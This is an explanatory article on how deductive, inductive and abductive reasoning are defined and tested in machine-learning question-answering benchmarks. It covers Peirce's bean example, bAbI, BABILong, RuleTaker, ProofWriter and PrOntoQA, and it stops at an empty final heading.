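# Inductive, deductive and abductive reasoning in question-answering benchmarks for machine learning

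## Deduction, induction and abduction, and what it means to test them

Deduction, induction and abduction are three ways of inferring a new statement from statements one already accepts. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are true. Induction goes from particular instances to a general rule, and abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Either of these can lead to a false conclusion from true premises. Philosophers have used this division since the nineteenth century. People who build machine-learning systems have used it to design tests since 2015, when researchers at Facebook published bAbI, a collection of artificial question-and-answer tasks. They write questions of each kind, usually with a computer program, and count how many a system answers correctly. A high score is much harder to interpret than to compute, and the first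 difficulty is how the three kinds of inference are defined.

### Peirce's bag of beans

The division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction comes from the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians before about 1865 commonly sorted arguments into necessary and probable ones. Peirce came to think that there were two quite different kinds of probable argument. His August 1878 magazine essay *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, reprinted in the collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), uses a bag of beans to explain the difference. "Hypothesis" was his word at the time for what he later called abduction.

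The example needs only three statements:

- Rule: every bean in the bag is white.
- Case: this handful came out of the bag.
- Result: every bean in this handful is white.

Someone who knows the rule and takes a handful from the bag can conclude, without looking, that the handful is white. This is deduction, which infers the result from the rule and the case. If someone who does not know what is in the bag draws a handful, finds every bean white and concludes that the whole bag is white, this is induction, which infers the rule from the case and the result. Peirce used a different example for hypothesis. He enters a room with several bags of different beans and sees a handful of white beans on the table. He searches and finds that one of the bags holds only white beans, so he guesses that the handful came from that bag. This infers the case from the rule and the result.

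Each inference derives one of the three statements from the other two, so there are only three forms. Swapping the two premises of the deduction gives the same deduction.

Peirce also gave a version of the example with proportions. If two thirds of the beans in the bag are white, then about two thirds of a random handful are probably white. He still counted this as deduction because it applies a known rule to a case. Most tests of machine reasoning use the word more strictly, for conclusions that must be true if the premises are true.

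The two uncertain forms, induction and hypothesis, differ in how far their conclusions go beyond what has been observed. Peirce wrote that we use induction to conclude that facts like the observed ones hold in cases we have not examined, and hypothesis to conclude that something quite different from anything observed is the case. He imagined an anonymous note on a torn piece of paper. Searchers find another piece in a desk that only the suspect could open, and its torn edge fits the first. Induction alone would justify expecting the edges to match in still finer irregularities. Concluding that the suspect wrote the note requires hypothesis, which Peirce called "a bolder and more perilous step". He thought hypothesis in general was "a weak kind of argument" that often leaves us merely surmising that something may be so.

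The border between induction and abduction is not sharp. Igor Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), distinguishes them by what the inference appeals to. Induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction appeals, explicitly or implicitly, to what would explain the observations. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, and concludes that all elephants are grey may therefore be doing either. The inference is abductive if they reach that conclusion because a universal rule would best explain what they have seen. The wording is the same in both cases, which is one reason for the later disputes over which form of reasoning a given dataset tests.

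### The same patterns in symbols

First-order logic, the standard formal language for "all" and "some", shows the structure of the three kinds of reasoning. The formula ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) means "for every x, if x is F, then x is G". Let F(x) mean "x stood in the rain", let G(x) mean "x is wet", and let a be a particular bicycle.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | ∀x (F(x) → G(x)); F(a) | G(a) | Everything that stood in the rain is wet. The bicycle stood in the rain. So the bicycle is wet. |
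| Induction | F(a₁), G(a₁); … ; F(aₙ), G(aₙ) | ∀x (F(x) → G(x)) | The bicycle, the bench and the bucket stood in the rain, and they are wet. So everything that stood in the rain is wet. |
| Abduction | ∀x (F(x) → G(x)); G(a) | F(a) | Everything that stood in the rain is wet. The bicycle is wet. So the bicycle stood in the rain. |

Induction has a weaker variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls singular predictive inference. It draws a conclusion about the next instance without inferring a general rule. For example, the bicycle, the bench and the bucket got wet, so the chair beside them will be wet too.

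A pattern of reasoning guarantees its conclusion if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. The deduction passes this test, because a bicycle that stood in the rain and stayed dry would contradict the first premise. The induction fails, because a tent could stand in the rain under a tarpaulin and stay dry, which would make the rule false while every premise about the bicycle, the bench and the bucket remained true. The abduction also fails, because somebody could have washed the bicycle with a hose in a dry garage. Logic textbooks list this last pattern as a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It is a fallacy when offered as a proof, but it can be a sensible guess about what probably happened.

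Deduction is also monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. Abduction lacks this property, as Douven illustrates with an example. Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and someone has just seen them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they made up. Then one learns that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to settle, and the inference no longer looks good, although none of the earlier information was wrong. New information can undermine inductive inferences in the same way.

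The type of reasoning a question requires affects how its answers can be scored. A program can work out the answer to a deductive question from the premises, and no other answer is defensible. An inductive question rarely has only one defensible answer. For example, the obvious number to follow 2, 4, 8 is 16, by doubling, but the rule n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and its next value is 14. A marker who accepts only 16 is relying on a preference for simpler rules, which is reasonable but not stated in the question. Asking for the next instance instead of the rule makes marking easier, but a system can predict that instance correctly from a rule that would fail on the one after.

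Abductive questions have the same problem, but worse. Under a common formal definition, a hypothesis H explains an observation O, given background rules T, if T and H together entail O and do not contradict each other. Suppose T also contains the rule that anything somebody has just washed is wet. Then the wet bicycle is explained equally well by "the bicycle stood in the rain", by "somebody has just washed the bicycle", and by the claim that both happened. Requiring the smallest sufficient hypothesis rules out the last of these but leaves the first two tied. Question writers therefore have to narrow the options. They can build a world in which only one missing fact would explain the observation, give a short list of candidates and ask for the most plausible, or have people judge free-form answers. Each method makes scoring possible by adding a convention, and a system can lose marks for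 a defensible answer that falls outside it.

### Forming a hypothesis and choosing one

Peirce later moved away from his 1878 account. In the manuscript of *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he wrote that defining induction and abduction by rearranging a syllogism conveys little of their real nature to anyone who doesn't already know the subject well, and that he no longer introduced them that way. He also admitted that he had confused abduction with a type of induction in a paper written after the beans essay. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he explained abduction as a response to surprise. When an event upsets our expectations, we feel the need for a new idea that would fit it to what we already know, and abduction is the reasoning by which we form such a hypothesis.

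Peirce gave abduction a schema too: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody can arrive at a new idea this way, because A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before the inference begins. The objection seems right, and it shows that "abduction" had been used for both coming up with an explanation and deciding whether to take it seriously.

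Later philosophers concentrated on how to decide between hypotheses. Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. The book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes a passage in which he says we must be able to reject the rival hypotheses before inferring that the favoured one is true. He thought hypotheses should be compared on criteria such as simplicity, plausibility, how much they explain and how ad hoc they are, but he did not say how to measure or weigh them. He also held that sound induction is a special case of this inference, since we are justified in believing "all the beans are white" when it best explains why the observed beans are white.

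In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) held that we may infer only the best of the available competing explanations, and only if it is good enough, so sometimes the right response is to accept none. He also distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but explains almost nothing. Lipton thought scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. A question that asks for "the best explanation" can mean either, so a respondent who picks the lovelier explanation over the likelier one has not obviously made a mistake.

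*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, draws on this history to divide abduction into hypothesis generation, which means producing candidate explanations for an observation, and hypothesis selection, which means judging the candidates and picking one. Researchers have used "abduction" both for datasets that ask for a free-text explanation or a missing fact and for datasets that offer a choice between options. The survey mentions one earlier review that found abduction the easiest of the three forms of reasoning for language models, and another study that found models deduced well but struggled with abduction. Salimi and colleagues attribute these mixed results to differences in how researchers turn abduction into a concrete task with a score.

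The two tasks give different evidence. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best explanation someone has considered may be only "the best of a bad lot". Douven thinks this objection is serious because people hardly ever consider every possible explanation. The writer of a multiple-choice question avoids this problem by including a good answer. Picking that answer shows that a system can rank explanations somebody else thought of, but not whether it would have thought of the answer itself.

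### What a test would have to show

When a question has one correct answer and a system gives it, the system may have made the inference or reached the answer some other way. Explaining how to tell these cases apart requires a few terms from machine learning.

A machine-learning system learns from training questions with known answers, and researchers then test it on questions it has not seen. In a synthetic question set, a program generates the questions from a simulated world or a set of logical formulas, so the correct answers are known in advance. Test questions are in-distribution if the program generated them in the same way as the training questions, and out-of-distribution if it generated them differently, for example with longer arguments or unfamiliar names.

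Most systems tested today are language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and answer questions by generating it. A model often does better when it writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering. The steps can be worth reading, but steps that look correct do not by themselves prove that the model used them to reach its answer.

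A system can score perfectly on a set of questions without making the inference they are meant to test. For example, a program might write questions about wet objects, each beginning with the rule that everything that stood in the rain is wet. In half of them, the next sentence is "The bicycle stood in the rain", the question is whether the bicycle is wet, and the answer is "yes". In the other half, the next sentence is about a bench, the question is still about the bicycle, and the answer is "cannot tell". The object names vary from question to question. A system trained on thousands of these questions could learn to apply the rule. It could also learn to answer "yes" if the object in the question appears earlier in the text and "cannot tell" if it does not. This second method uses a shortcut, a surface regularity that predicts the right answer without the inference, and it gives the right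 answer to every new in-distribution question.

Adding a distractor, a statement that isn't needed for the answer, exposes the shortcut. When "The bicycle is red" is added to the questions about the bench, the correct answer is still "cannot tell", but the system with the shortcut now answers "yes". A system that had learned to apply the rule would not change its answer.

An experiment can test whether a system reasons or matches patterns. In the sense a test can measure, reasoning means applying a general procedure that works on every question with the same logical structure. Pattern matching means relying on surface regularities that happened to accompany the right answers in training. A system that reasons should keep its accuracy when an experimenter changes the names, the wording, the order of the statements or the length of the argument, while a system that matches patterns should lose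 accuracy when a change breaks the regularity it relied on. The accuracy has to be high to begin with, because a system that guesses between yes and no scores about 50% before and after any change.

Reordering the statements in a question must not change its meaning. This is no problem for a list of logical premises, but it can be for a story in which John picks up the milk and then walks to the garden. Accuracy can also fall with length even when a system uses no shortcut. Suppose a system has an independent 98% chance of applying each step of a correct procedure successfully, and any error makes the answer wrong. It will get about 82% of ten-step questions right and about 36% of fifty-step questions. The size and shape of the decline therefore matter more than whether there is one.

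Changing names works most cleanly as a test of deduction, because the validity of an argument does not depend on them. The bicycle argument would be just as valid with invented words, and they would make a better test, since a language model has read many sentences about rain and may know the answer without using the premises. In abduction, the names carry relevant information. Rain is a good explanation for a wet bicycle but a poor one for a wet submarine, so a system should change its answer if the bicycle becomes a submarine. An experimenter who wants to test abduction by renaming has to state all the relevant background in the question or choose names that do not affect how plausible the candidate explanations are.

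It is also hard to know which questions are new to a large language model. A researcher who trained a small network on one question set knew what was in its training data. A large model's training text is vast and may include the published test itself, and a question that looks out-of-distribution to its author may closely resemble thousands in that text. Generating new questions makes it less likely that the model was trained on exact copies, but it helps less when the questions follow familiar templates.

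The two descriptions can both be true of the same system. A system might follow a procedure that works for any names but fails beyond a certain length, or infer correctly on most questions but fall back on a shortcut when a familiar phrase appears. People who learn long division but make mistakes with seven-digit numbers have still learned more than a list of answers. For machines too, it is often useful to measure how wide a range of changes to the questions a model can handle without losing accuracy. That range can differ between deduction, induction and abduction in the same model.

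## How the bAbI question sets were built, and how systems passed them

Two of the 20 tasks in bAbI are called "basic deduction" and "basic induction". Weston, Bordes and colleagues presented bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) as groundwork for systems that can hold a conversation. A program can grade one-word answers more easily than a conversation. They also thought existing tests, such as school science exams, were hard to learn from. One exam question may require common sense, deduction and working out whom "she" refers to, so it is hard to tell why a system got it wrong.

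### A small world that writes its own questions

The stories in bAbI come from a program that works like an old text adventure game. Its world contains people, places and objects. A person has a location and may be hungry, an object has a size and a colour, and a place has neighbouring places in various directions. People act through commands such as go, get, drop and give. The program rules out commands that make no sense, such as picking up an object that someone else is holding. Some people follow rules, such as looking for food when hungry, and otherwise the program can choose valid commands at random.

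Suppose the commands are "joe go playground", "bob go office" and "joe get football". The program turns them into a question as follows:

1. It runs the commands and updates the world. Joe is now in the playground with the football, and Bob is in the office.
2. It turns each command into a sentence using templates and lists of synonyms. "Get" can become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", so the last command might read "Joe grabbed the football."
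3. It asks where the football is and reads the answer, "playground", from the state of the world.
4. It records which sentences a reader needs for that answer, here the two about Joe.

Every answer is a word or a short list of words, so it can be marked right or wrong. The vocabulary is only about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues also released the questions in Hindi and in a version with shuffled English words that humans cannot read. A system that learns only from the training questions should do about equally well on all three versions, while one that relies on outside knowledge of English probably would not.

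### The comparison with software tests

Weston and colleagues wanted each task to test one skill, so that a failure would show where the problem was, as when programmers test each function of a program separately. For example, task 1 requires a single sentence from the story, task 2 requires combining two sentences, and task 7 requires counting. Each task has 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and a system passes if it answers at least 95% of the test questions correctly. Weston and colleagues described both the pass mark and the number of training questions as arbitrary.

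"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering", the paper that introduced bAbI, says that a system that solves all the tasks is not necessarily close to full reasoning, but one that fails a task will probably also fail real-world tasks that need the same kind of reasoning. This is sensible if the tasks are prerequisites, since a system that can't locate a football in a three-sentence story is unlikely to locate one in a novel.

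A particular failure is harder to interpret. The Memory Network, a system described below, scored 100% on questions like "Where is Mary?" but 47% on yes-or-no questions like "Is John in the playground?", although both need only one sentence from the story. Weston and colleagues traced the problem to the network's scoring formula, which could not relate a question, a sentence and a "yes" or "no" all at once. The low score reflected a real fault, but the network could apparently find the right sentence and failed at using it to answer yes or no.

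### Gertrude the sheep and Greg the swan

In the example for task 15, basic deduction, the story states that sheep are afraid of wolves, cats of dogs and mice of cats, and that Gertrude is a sheep. The question is what Gertrude is afraid of, and the answer is "wolves". The least procedure that works takes two look-ups:

1. Find the sentence that gives Gertrude's kind: sheep.
2. Find the sentence that gives what sheep fear: wolves.

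This has the same form as the argument about the wet bicycle. The sentences about cats and mice are distractors. The conclusion is certain only if "sheep are afraid of wolves" means that every sheep is. In ordinary English, the sentence could be true even if one sheep were not. The answers assume the strict reading, which a system can learn from the training questions.

The example for task 16, basic induction, has a swan named Lily who is white, someone named Bernhard who is green, and another swan named Greg. The question is what colour Greg is, and the answer is "white". This takes three look-ups:

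1. Find Greg's kind: swan.
2. Find another swan: Lily.
3. Find Lily's colour and copy it: white.

This procedure never needs the rule that all swans are white. It is a singular predictive inference, from one swan to another. A system that formed the rule and applied it to Greg would give the same answer, so the score doesn't show which method a system used. It would be reasonable to answer that the story doesn't give Greg's colour, but that answer would be marked wrong. Weston and colleagues did not claim that the tasks covered much of deduction or induction. They described both as "inheritance of properties" and left a full analysis to later work.

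None of the 20 tasks has abduction in its name. Task 20, on people's motives, comes closest to testing it, with questions such as why John went to the kitchen. The answer is "hungry", but the story includes a statement that John is hungry, so a system only has to find the explanation in the text and doesn't have to produce one itself.

### The first scores

Weston and colleagues compared several kinds of system. The simplest, an N-gram classifier, finds the story sentences that share a word with the question, takes short runs of words from them, and learns which answers tend to go with those runs. They also tested an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads the story in order and must retain whatever it will need for the answer. Finally, they built a more traditional system around a structured support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier, and used existing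 tools to resolve pronouns and analyse sentences for it.

The Memory Network, which Weston and two colleagues had introduced in 2014, stores every sentence of the story separately. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers by adding up the learned lists for its words, and does the same for the question. It picks the sentence that best matches the question, then a second sentence that best matches the question and the first sentence together. Finally, it ranks the possible answer words against the sentences it has picked.

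The 2015 paper extended this design in three ways. One extension let the network determine how many sentences to look up. Another represented sentences by runs of up to three words, so that word order mattered. The last replaced the simple matching formula with a small neural network that could represent more complicated relations between question and sentence.

| System | Deduction (task 15) | Induction (task 16) |
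|---|---|---|
| N-gram classifier | 20% | 43% |
| LSTM | 21% | 23% |
| Structured SVM with outside tools | 96% | 24% |
| Original Memory Network | 74% | 27% |
| With a variable number of look-ups | 73% | 100% |
| With variable look-ups and word order | 100% | 100% |
| With all three extensions | 100% | 100% |

The N-gram classifier and the LSTM learned only from stories, questions and answers. The Memory Networks and the SVM were also told, during training but not during the test, which sentences were needed to answer each question. For the question about Greg, these were the sentence saying what kind of animal he is and both sentences about Lily. The network then has to learn to repeat a sequence of look-ups it has been shown, which is much easier than discovering the sequence from the answer "white" alone. Weston and colleagues acknowledged that this was far more help than a system could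 usually expect.

The original network could look up only two sentences, but the question about Greg needs three. Once the network could look up a third, its score on induction rose from 27% to 100%. On deduction, the extra look-ups made no difference, but including word order did, probably because an unordered collection of words does not show whether cats fear dogs or dogs fear cats. The two changes fixed a limit on memory access and a crude representation of sentences, and neither added anything specific to induction or deduction.

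The fully extended network needed only 100 training questions to pass either the deduction or the induction task. When Weston and colleagues trained one such network on all 20 tasks together, it scored 100% on deduction but 94% on induction, just below the pass mark. When trained on each task separately, it passed 16 of the 20, compared with 7 for the original network. Of the four tasks it failed, it needed 10,000 training questions to pass counting and 5,000 to pass lists, and it failed positional reasoning and path finding even with 10,000.

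### How later systems solved the tasks

A harder target remained. In the same paper, Weston and colleagues had called for a general method that could pass the tasks after training on at most 1,000 questions per task, with no information about which sentences matter. End-to-end Memory Networks, published by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2015, worked without that information but did not pass every task.

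Lee and colleagues took a different approach in *Reasoning in Vector Space* (2015). They separated the encoding of facts from the reasoning over them, and reached near-perfect accuracy on all 20 tasks. Their models drew on tensor product representations, which store a relation between two things as the product of their vectors (lists of numbers). A simple version of the idea is enough for Gertrude. Let g, s and w be vectors for Gertrude, sheep and wolves, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Store "Gertrude is a sheep" as the matrix gsᵀ and "sheep fear wolves" as swᵀ. Then

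gᵀ(gsᵀ)(swᵀ) = (gᵀg)(sᵀs)wᵀ = wᵀ,

because gᵀg and sᵀs both equal 1. The result is the vector for wolves, so the deduction amounts to a few multiplications. The colour of Greg can be found in a similar way, by going from Greg to swan, back from swan to Lily, and from Lily to white. This makes it clear how little reasoning the two tasks require once the sentences are in a suitable form. Much of the difficulty for a learning system is in finding that form.

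Other researchers built networks that learned to manage a memory while being trained only on the answers. The differentiable neural computer, which Graves and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2016, learns where to write information in an external memory and where to read it back. A single network trained on all the tasks together failed only two of them. The recurrent entity network, which Henaff and colleagues introduced later that year, has a set of memory slots that it updates with every sentence, so that one slot can keep track of, say, Mary and another of the milk. It was the first to pass all 20 tasks with 10,000 training questions per task. These systems needed less guidance than the 2015 Memory Networks but ten times as many training questions, so they did not meet the target of 1,000 per task.

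### Answering without the question

High scores on bAbI would mean less if systems could get them while ignoring part of the input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this with a Key-Value Memory Network, a later relative of the original design. In one version of the data, they kept each story with its correct answer but assigned the questions at random, so a network trained on it could learn only from the stories. In another, they kept the questions and scrambled the stories, so the network could learn only from the questions.

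The network scored above 80% on four of the 20 tasks when given only the stories, including 100% on the task about people's motives. It scored 91% on reasoning about size when given only the questions, compared with 93% when given both. It could do this if objects kept roughly the same sizes from story to story, because a box that fit in the suitcase in one story would fit in the others.

On basic deduction, the network scored 100% with the full input, 64% with only the story and 34% with only the question. The story evidently narrows down the answer, perhaps because some animals are named as the feared one more than once. But the network also used the question, since it scored 36 points higher with both parts than with the story alone. This is decent evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to answer from only one part, though it doesn't show how the network used the two together.

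On basic induction, the network scored 48% with the full input and 47% with the story alone, so the question barely helped. But because this network never learned the task, its scores don't show whether the extended Memory Network, which scored 100%, could have solved it without the question.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a dataset report such partial-input scores alongside the full ones. They suspected that researchers had a reason to leave them out, because a paper introducing a dataset may be easier to publish without unflattering results.

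### bAbI inside a book

Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) reused the bAbI tasks in *BABILong*. They hid the sentences of each story, in their original order, among passages from books and asked language models the usual questions. Testers can add as much book text as they like. The ready-made versions range from no added text to 10 million tokens, the word pieces that language models read. About 89,000 words make 128,000 tokens.

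Popular language models did badly on long texts, making effective use of only 10–20% of the text they could take in, according to Kuratov and colleagues. Many struggled even with no added text. Their median accuracy was then 99% on questions whose answers depend on one sentence, 64% on those that depend on two and 38% on those that depend on three. Basic deduction was among the hardest of the 20 tasks for these models, also with no added text. A far smaller network had passed it in 2015 after 100 training questions, so training on a type of question makes a large difference.

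Kuratov and colleagues found the same effect when they trained small models, with around 130 million adjustable numbers each, on individual BABILong tasks. The small models outperformed much larger general models. One of them, which processes text in segments and passes a memory from each segment to the next, could still answer questions that depended on a single sentence in texts of 50 million tokens. However, they pointed out that bAbI's small vocabulary helped, because a trained model can quickly learn which words mark a bAbI sentence and therefore which sentences to keep. They added irrelevant sentences with the same vocabulary, but this only partly reduced the advantage.

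More recent models do much better on the tasks that people still run. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested four models in August 2026 on the first three tasks, with up to 32,000 tokens of text. GPT-5.5 answered 92% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 72%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 33% and Claude Haiku 4.5 20%. The two smaller models' scores are suspiciously low for such questions, perhaps partly because the first line of the output had to match the expected answer exactly. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because GPT-5.5 could write up to 2,048 tokens, including its reasoning, while the Claude models had a limit of 256.

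In long inputs, Opus 4.7 was much better at finding one sentence than at combining two. On single-sentence questions it scored 95–100% at 32,000 tokens. On two-sentence questions it scored 90% with no added text but only 35–40% at 32,000 tokens, based on 20 questions per length. Arjmandi then cut each input to a quarter of its length by removing book text, while keeping every bAbI sentence. Sonnet and Haiku improved by 8 to 10 points, but Opus and GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Opus still scored only 35% on the two-sentence questions at 32,000 tokens, so the amount of irrelevant text does not seem to explain its errors on them.

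Stanford AIMS Lab's *BABILong*, an entry in a database of test results, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems well. That fits GPT-5.5's score on the first three tasks. The averages that Kuratov and colleagues reported for long texts cover only the first five tasks, which are about who is where, who has what, or which place lies north of another. Neither set of scores measures how well a model would work out Gertrude's fears or Greg's colour from sentences scattered through a novel.

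## Deduction: answering from stated facts and rules

The deduction task in bAbI takes two look-ups, and its rules are always about which animals fear which. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built a harder question set that gives the system new rules with every question and requires conclusions that take several steps to reach. People now call it RuleTaker, after their name for the networks they trained on it, and several later sets follow its design.

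### How a program writes a deductive question

Each RuleTaker question has a short text made up of facts and rules, and a statement that the system must mark true or false. A program writes the questions as follows:

1. It draws names, attributes and relations at random and combines them into up to 16 facts and 9 rules in a formal notation.
2. It applies every rule that fits the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows.
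3. It throws the facts and rules away if they contradict each other, or if none of the conclusions took enough steps to reach.
4. It chooses a statement that it has derived, or one that it could not derive. It records the answer, the proofs and the proof depth, which is the number of rule applications on the longest path from the facts to the statement.
5. It turns everything into English using templates.

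Suppose the program has produced these sentences:

- Facts: Anne is kind. Anne is green. Bob is kind. Bob is rough.
- Rules: Kind people are nice. If someone is nice and green then they are quiet. Quiet people are smart. Rough people are big.

In the first round, the program derives that Anne is nice, that Bob is nice and that Bob is big. In the next round it derives that Anne is quiet, and in the one after that it derives that Anne is smart. Then nothing new follows. If it chooses the statement "Anne is smart", the answer is "true" and the proof has depth 3:

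1. Anne is kind, and kind people are nice, so Anne is nice.
2. Anne is nice and green, and anyone who is both is quiet, so Anne is quiet.
3. Quiet people are smart, so Anne is smart.

The sentences about Bob and the rule about rough people are distractors. The program doesn't have to add distractors deliberately, because a random collection of facts and rules contains many that are not used in any one proof. A provable statement in RuleTaker typically depends on one to six of the 15 to 20 sentences in the text.

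Other programs start with a proof and then add distractors. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) points out that such programs do not check whether every step of the planted proof is necessary. If one of the distractors were "Green people are smart", a reader could get from Anne's colour to the answer in one step, and the recorded depth of 3 would be wrong. RuleTaker avoids this problem by searching for all the proofs and recording the depth of the shallowest.

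### False or unknown

The statement "Bob is smart" does not follow from the text about Anne and Bob. RuleTaker counts it as false because it uses the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be proved as false. People read a train timetable this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is "unknown", because the text doesn't say whether Bob is green, and if he is, he must be smart.

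*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents a revised version of RuleTaker with both closed-world and open-world scoring. In the open-world version, a statement is false only if its negation follows from the text.

Closed-world scoring is not strictly deductive, because added information can overturn its conclusions. Adding "Bob is green" to the text would change the answer to "Bob is smart" from "false" to "true". Rules containing "not" can give stranger results. Clark and colleagues mention the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working." From this rule alone, a closed-world system concludes that the car isn't working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

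Open-world scoring avoids this, but it makes scores at different depths harder to compare. An unprovable statement has no proof depth, so the dataset uses the depth of the deepest failed search for a proof. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that, without rebalancing, a model could answer "unknown" every time and get 66% of the questions right at depth 0 but only 4% at depth 5, so its accuracy would drop sharply with depth even though it did no reasoning.

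### Training on short proofs and testing on longer ones

Clark and colleagues used RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. They trained separate copies on questions up to different maximum depths, then tested every copy on questions up to depth 5, using facts and rules that were not in the training data.

| Deepest training questions | Accuracy at depth 1 | At depth 3 | At depth 5 |
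|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 58% | 20% | 11% |
| Depth 1 | 99% | 23% | 12% |
| Depth 2 | 99% | 71% | 37% |
| Depth 3 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Depth 5 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The copy trained at depth 0 did much worse than guessing on deep questions. Every true statement in its training data appeared in the text, so it learned to mark everything else false. This shortcut gave it a perfect score on depth-0 questions. It failed at greater depths because most of the statements there were true but had to be derived.

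The copy trained on questions up to depth 3 made almost no errors at depth 5. This is good evidence that it had not just learned a separate trick for each depth, although depth 5 is not very far beyond depth 3. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the network's answers matched those of a formal reasoner and left open whether it was "reasoning".

They also tested whether the answers depended on the right sentences. For statements that the best-trained network had correctly marked true, they deleted one sentence at a time and asked again. When they deleted a sentence that the proof didn't need, the answer stayed the same over 99% of the time. When they deleted a sentence that every proof needed, the answer should always have changed to "false", but it did so only 81% of the time.

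Changes in wording and subject lowered accuracy more. When paid volunteers rewrote the facts and rules in freer English, the same network scored 67% overall and only 25% on questions at depth 4. A network also trained on rewritten texts scored 99% on new ones. On the largest of four handwritten rule sets about electrical circuits, the network trained to depth 5 scored 77%, while the one trained only to depth 1 scored 98%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the errors to a pattern of statement and rule that the question-writing program had hardly ever produced for the 70,000 training questions.

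### Asking for the proof

A system can get a true-or-false answer right by luck, but it is unlikely to write a correct proof of several steps by luck. Tafjord and colleagues therefore trained a larger network, T5, to write the answer followed by the proof. The proof counted as correct only if it matched one of the recorded proofs exactly. (ProofWriter also has an abductive task, in which the system has to supply a missing fact.)

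On questions no deeper than those in training, almost all the answers and more than 90% of the proofs were correct. After training on questions up to depth 3, the network gave the right closed-world answer to 73% of depth-5 questions but a correct proof for only 27%. Exact matching counts a whole proof as wrong if one sentence number is wrong, but that alone can't explain a gap of about 45 points.

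Tafjord and colleagues also turned the steps of each proof into separate questions for the same network. At depth 5, only 14% of its proofs were both correct and consistent with its answers to those questions. The network generated its answer before its proof, so the answer did not have to depend on the proof.

They got much better results by running the network one step at a time. They trained another copy of T5 to read a text and write a single new conclusion that follows by one rule. An ordinary program added each conclusion to the text and ran the network again until it produced no new ones. The program then looked for the statement among the conclusions. Trained on texts up to depth 3, this system got 99% of the answers and 88% of the proofs right at depth 5.

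The improvement is partly due to the surrounding program. The network only has to take one step at a time, however deep the question, and the program keeps track of earlier conclusions. The program also never has to choose a promising step, because it collects every conclusion before searching them for the answer. This would be very slow for a text with many consequences.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

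Language models that write a chain of thought have to choose their own steps. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, created a question set called PrOntoQA to find out how well they do so. Its questions chain together up to five deductions of the same form as the one about the wet bicycle. Most of the names are invented, so that a model cannot answer from what it knows about the world. A question in this style might read:

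*Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a rompus. Yumpuses are not sour. Max is a wumpus. True or false: Max is not sour.*

The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate each line of a model's chain of thought back into logic. The program then checks whether the line follows from earlier ones, whether it skips a step, and whether it belongs to the proof of the statement. The line "Max is a yumpus" is valid and useful. Following it with "Max is a rompus" is also valid, but Saparov and He called such a step misleading because it leads away from the question about sourness.

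In September 2022, Saparov and He tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, giving each model eight worked examples before every question. Only the largest of the most recent versions did better than guessing. On the five-step questions with invented names, 93% of that model's steps were strictly valid and 6% were invalid. Its wrong proofs usually first went wrong at a misleading step. It sometimes returned to the right path, but became less likely to do so the longer it had been off it. Saparov and He concluded that the model could make individual deductions well but could not plan a proof.

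The model did fairly well on five-step questions when the rules appeared in the order the proof used them, but its accuracy fell to chance when they appeared in reverse. When the rules described true relationships between real categories, such as cats and mammals, five-step questions were no harder than three-step ones, because the model could use what it already knew to skip steps.

This model tended to get answers right about as often as it wrote acceptable proofs, unlike the network that wrote its answer before its proof. The scoring contributed to this match, since Saparov and He found it only when they accepted proofs that skipped steps. Writing the chain of thought first probably also contributed, because the model could use it when answering.

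A successor, PrOntoQA-OOD, followed in 2023. According to *Certify What You Plant*, the dataset lets experimenters control which deduction rules a proof uses and how the proof combines them. They can therefore give a model examples of one kind of proof and test it on another, which was not possible with the original dataset because it used only one rule.

### Longer proofs and newer models

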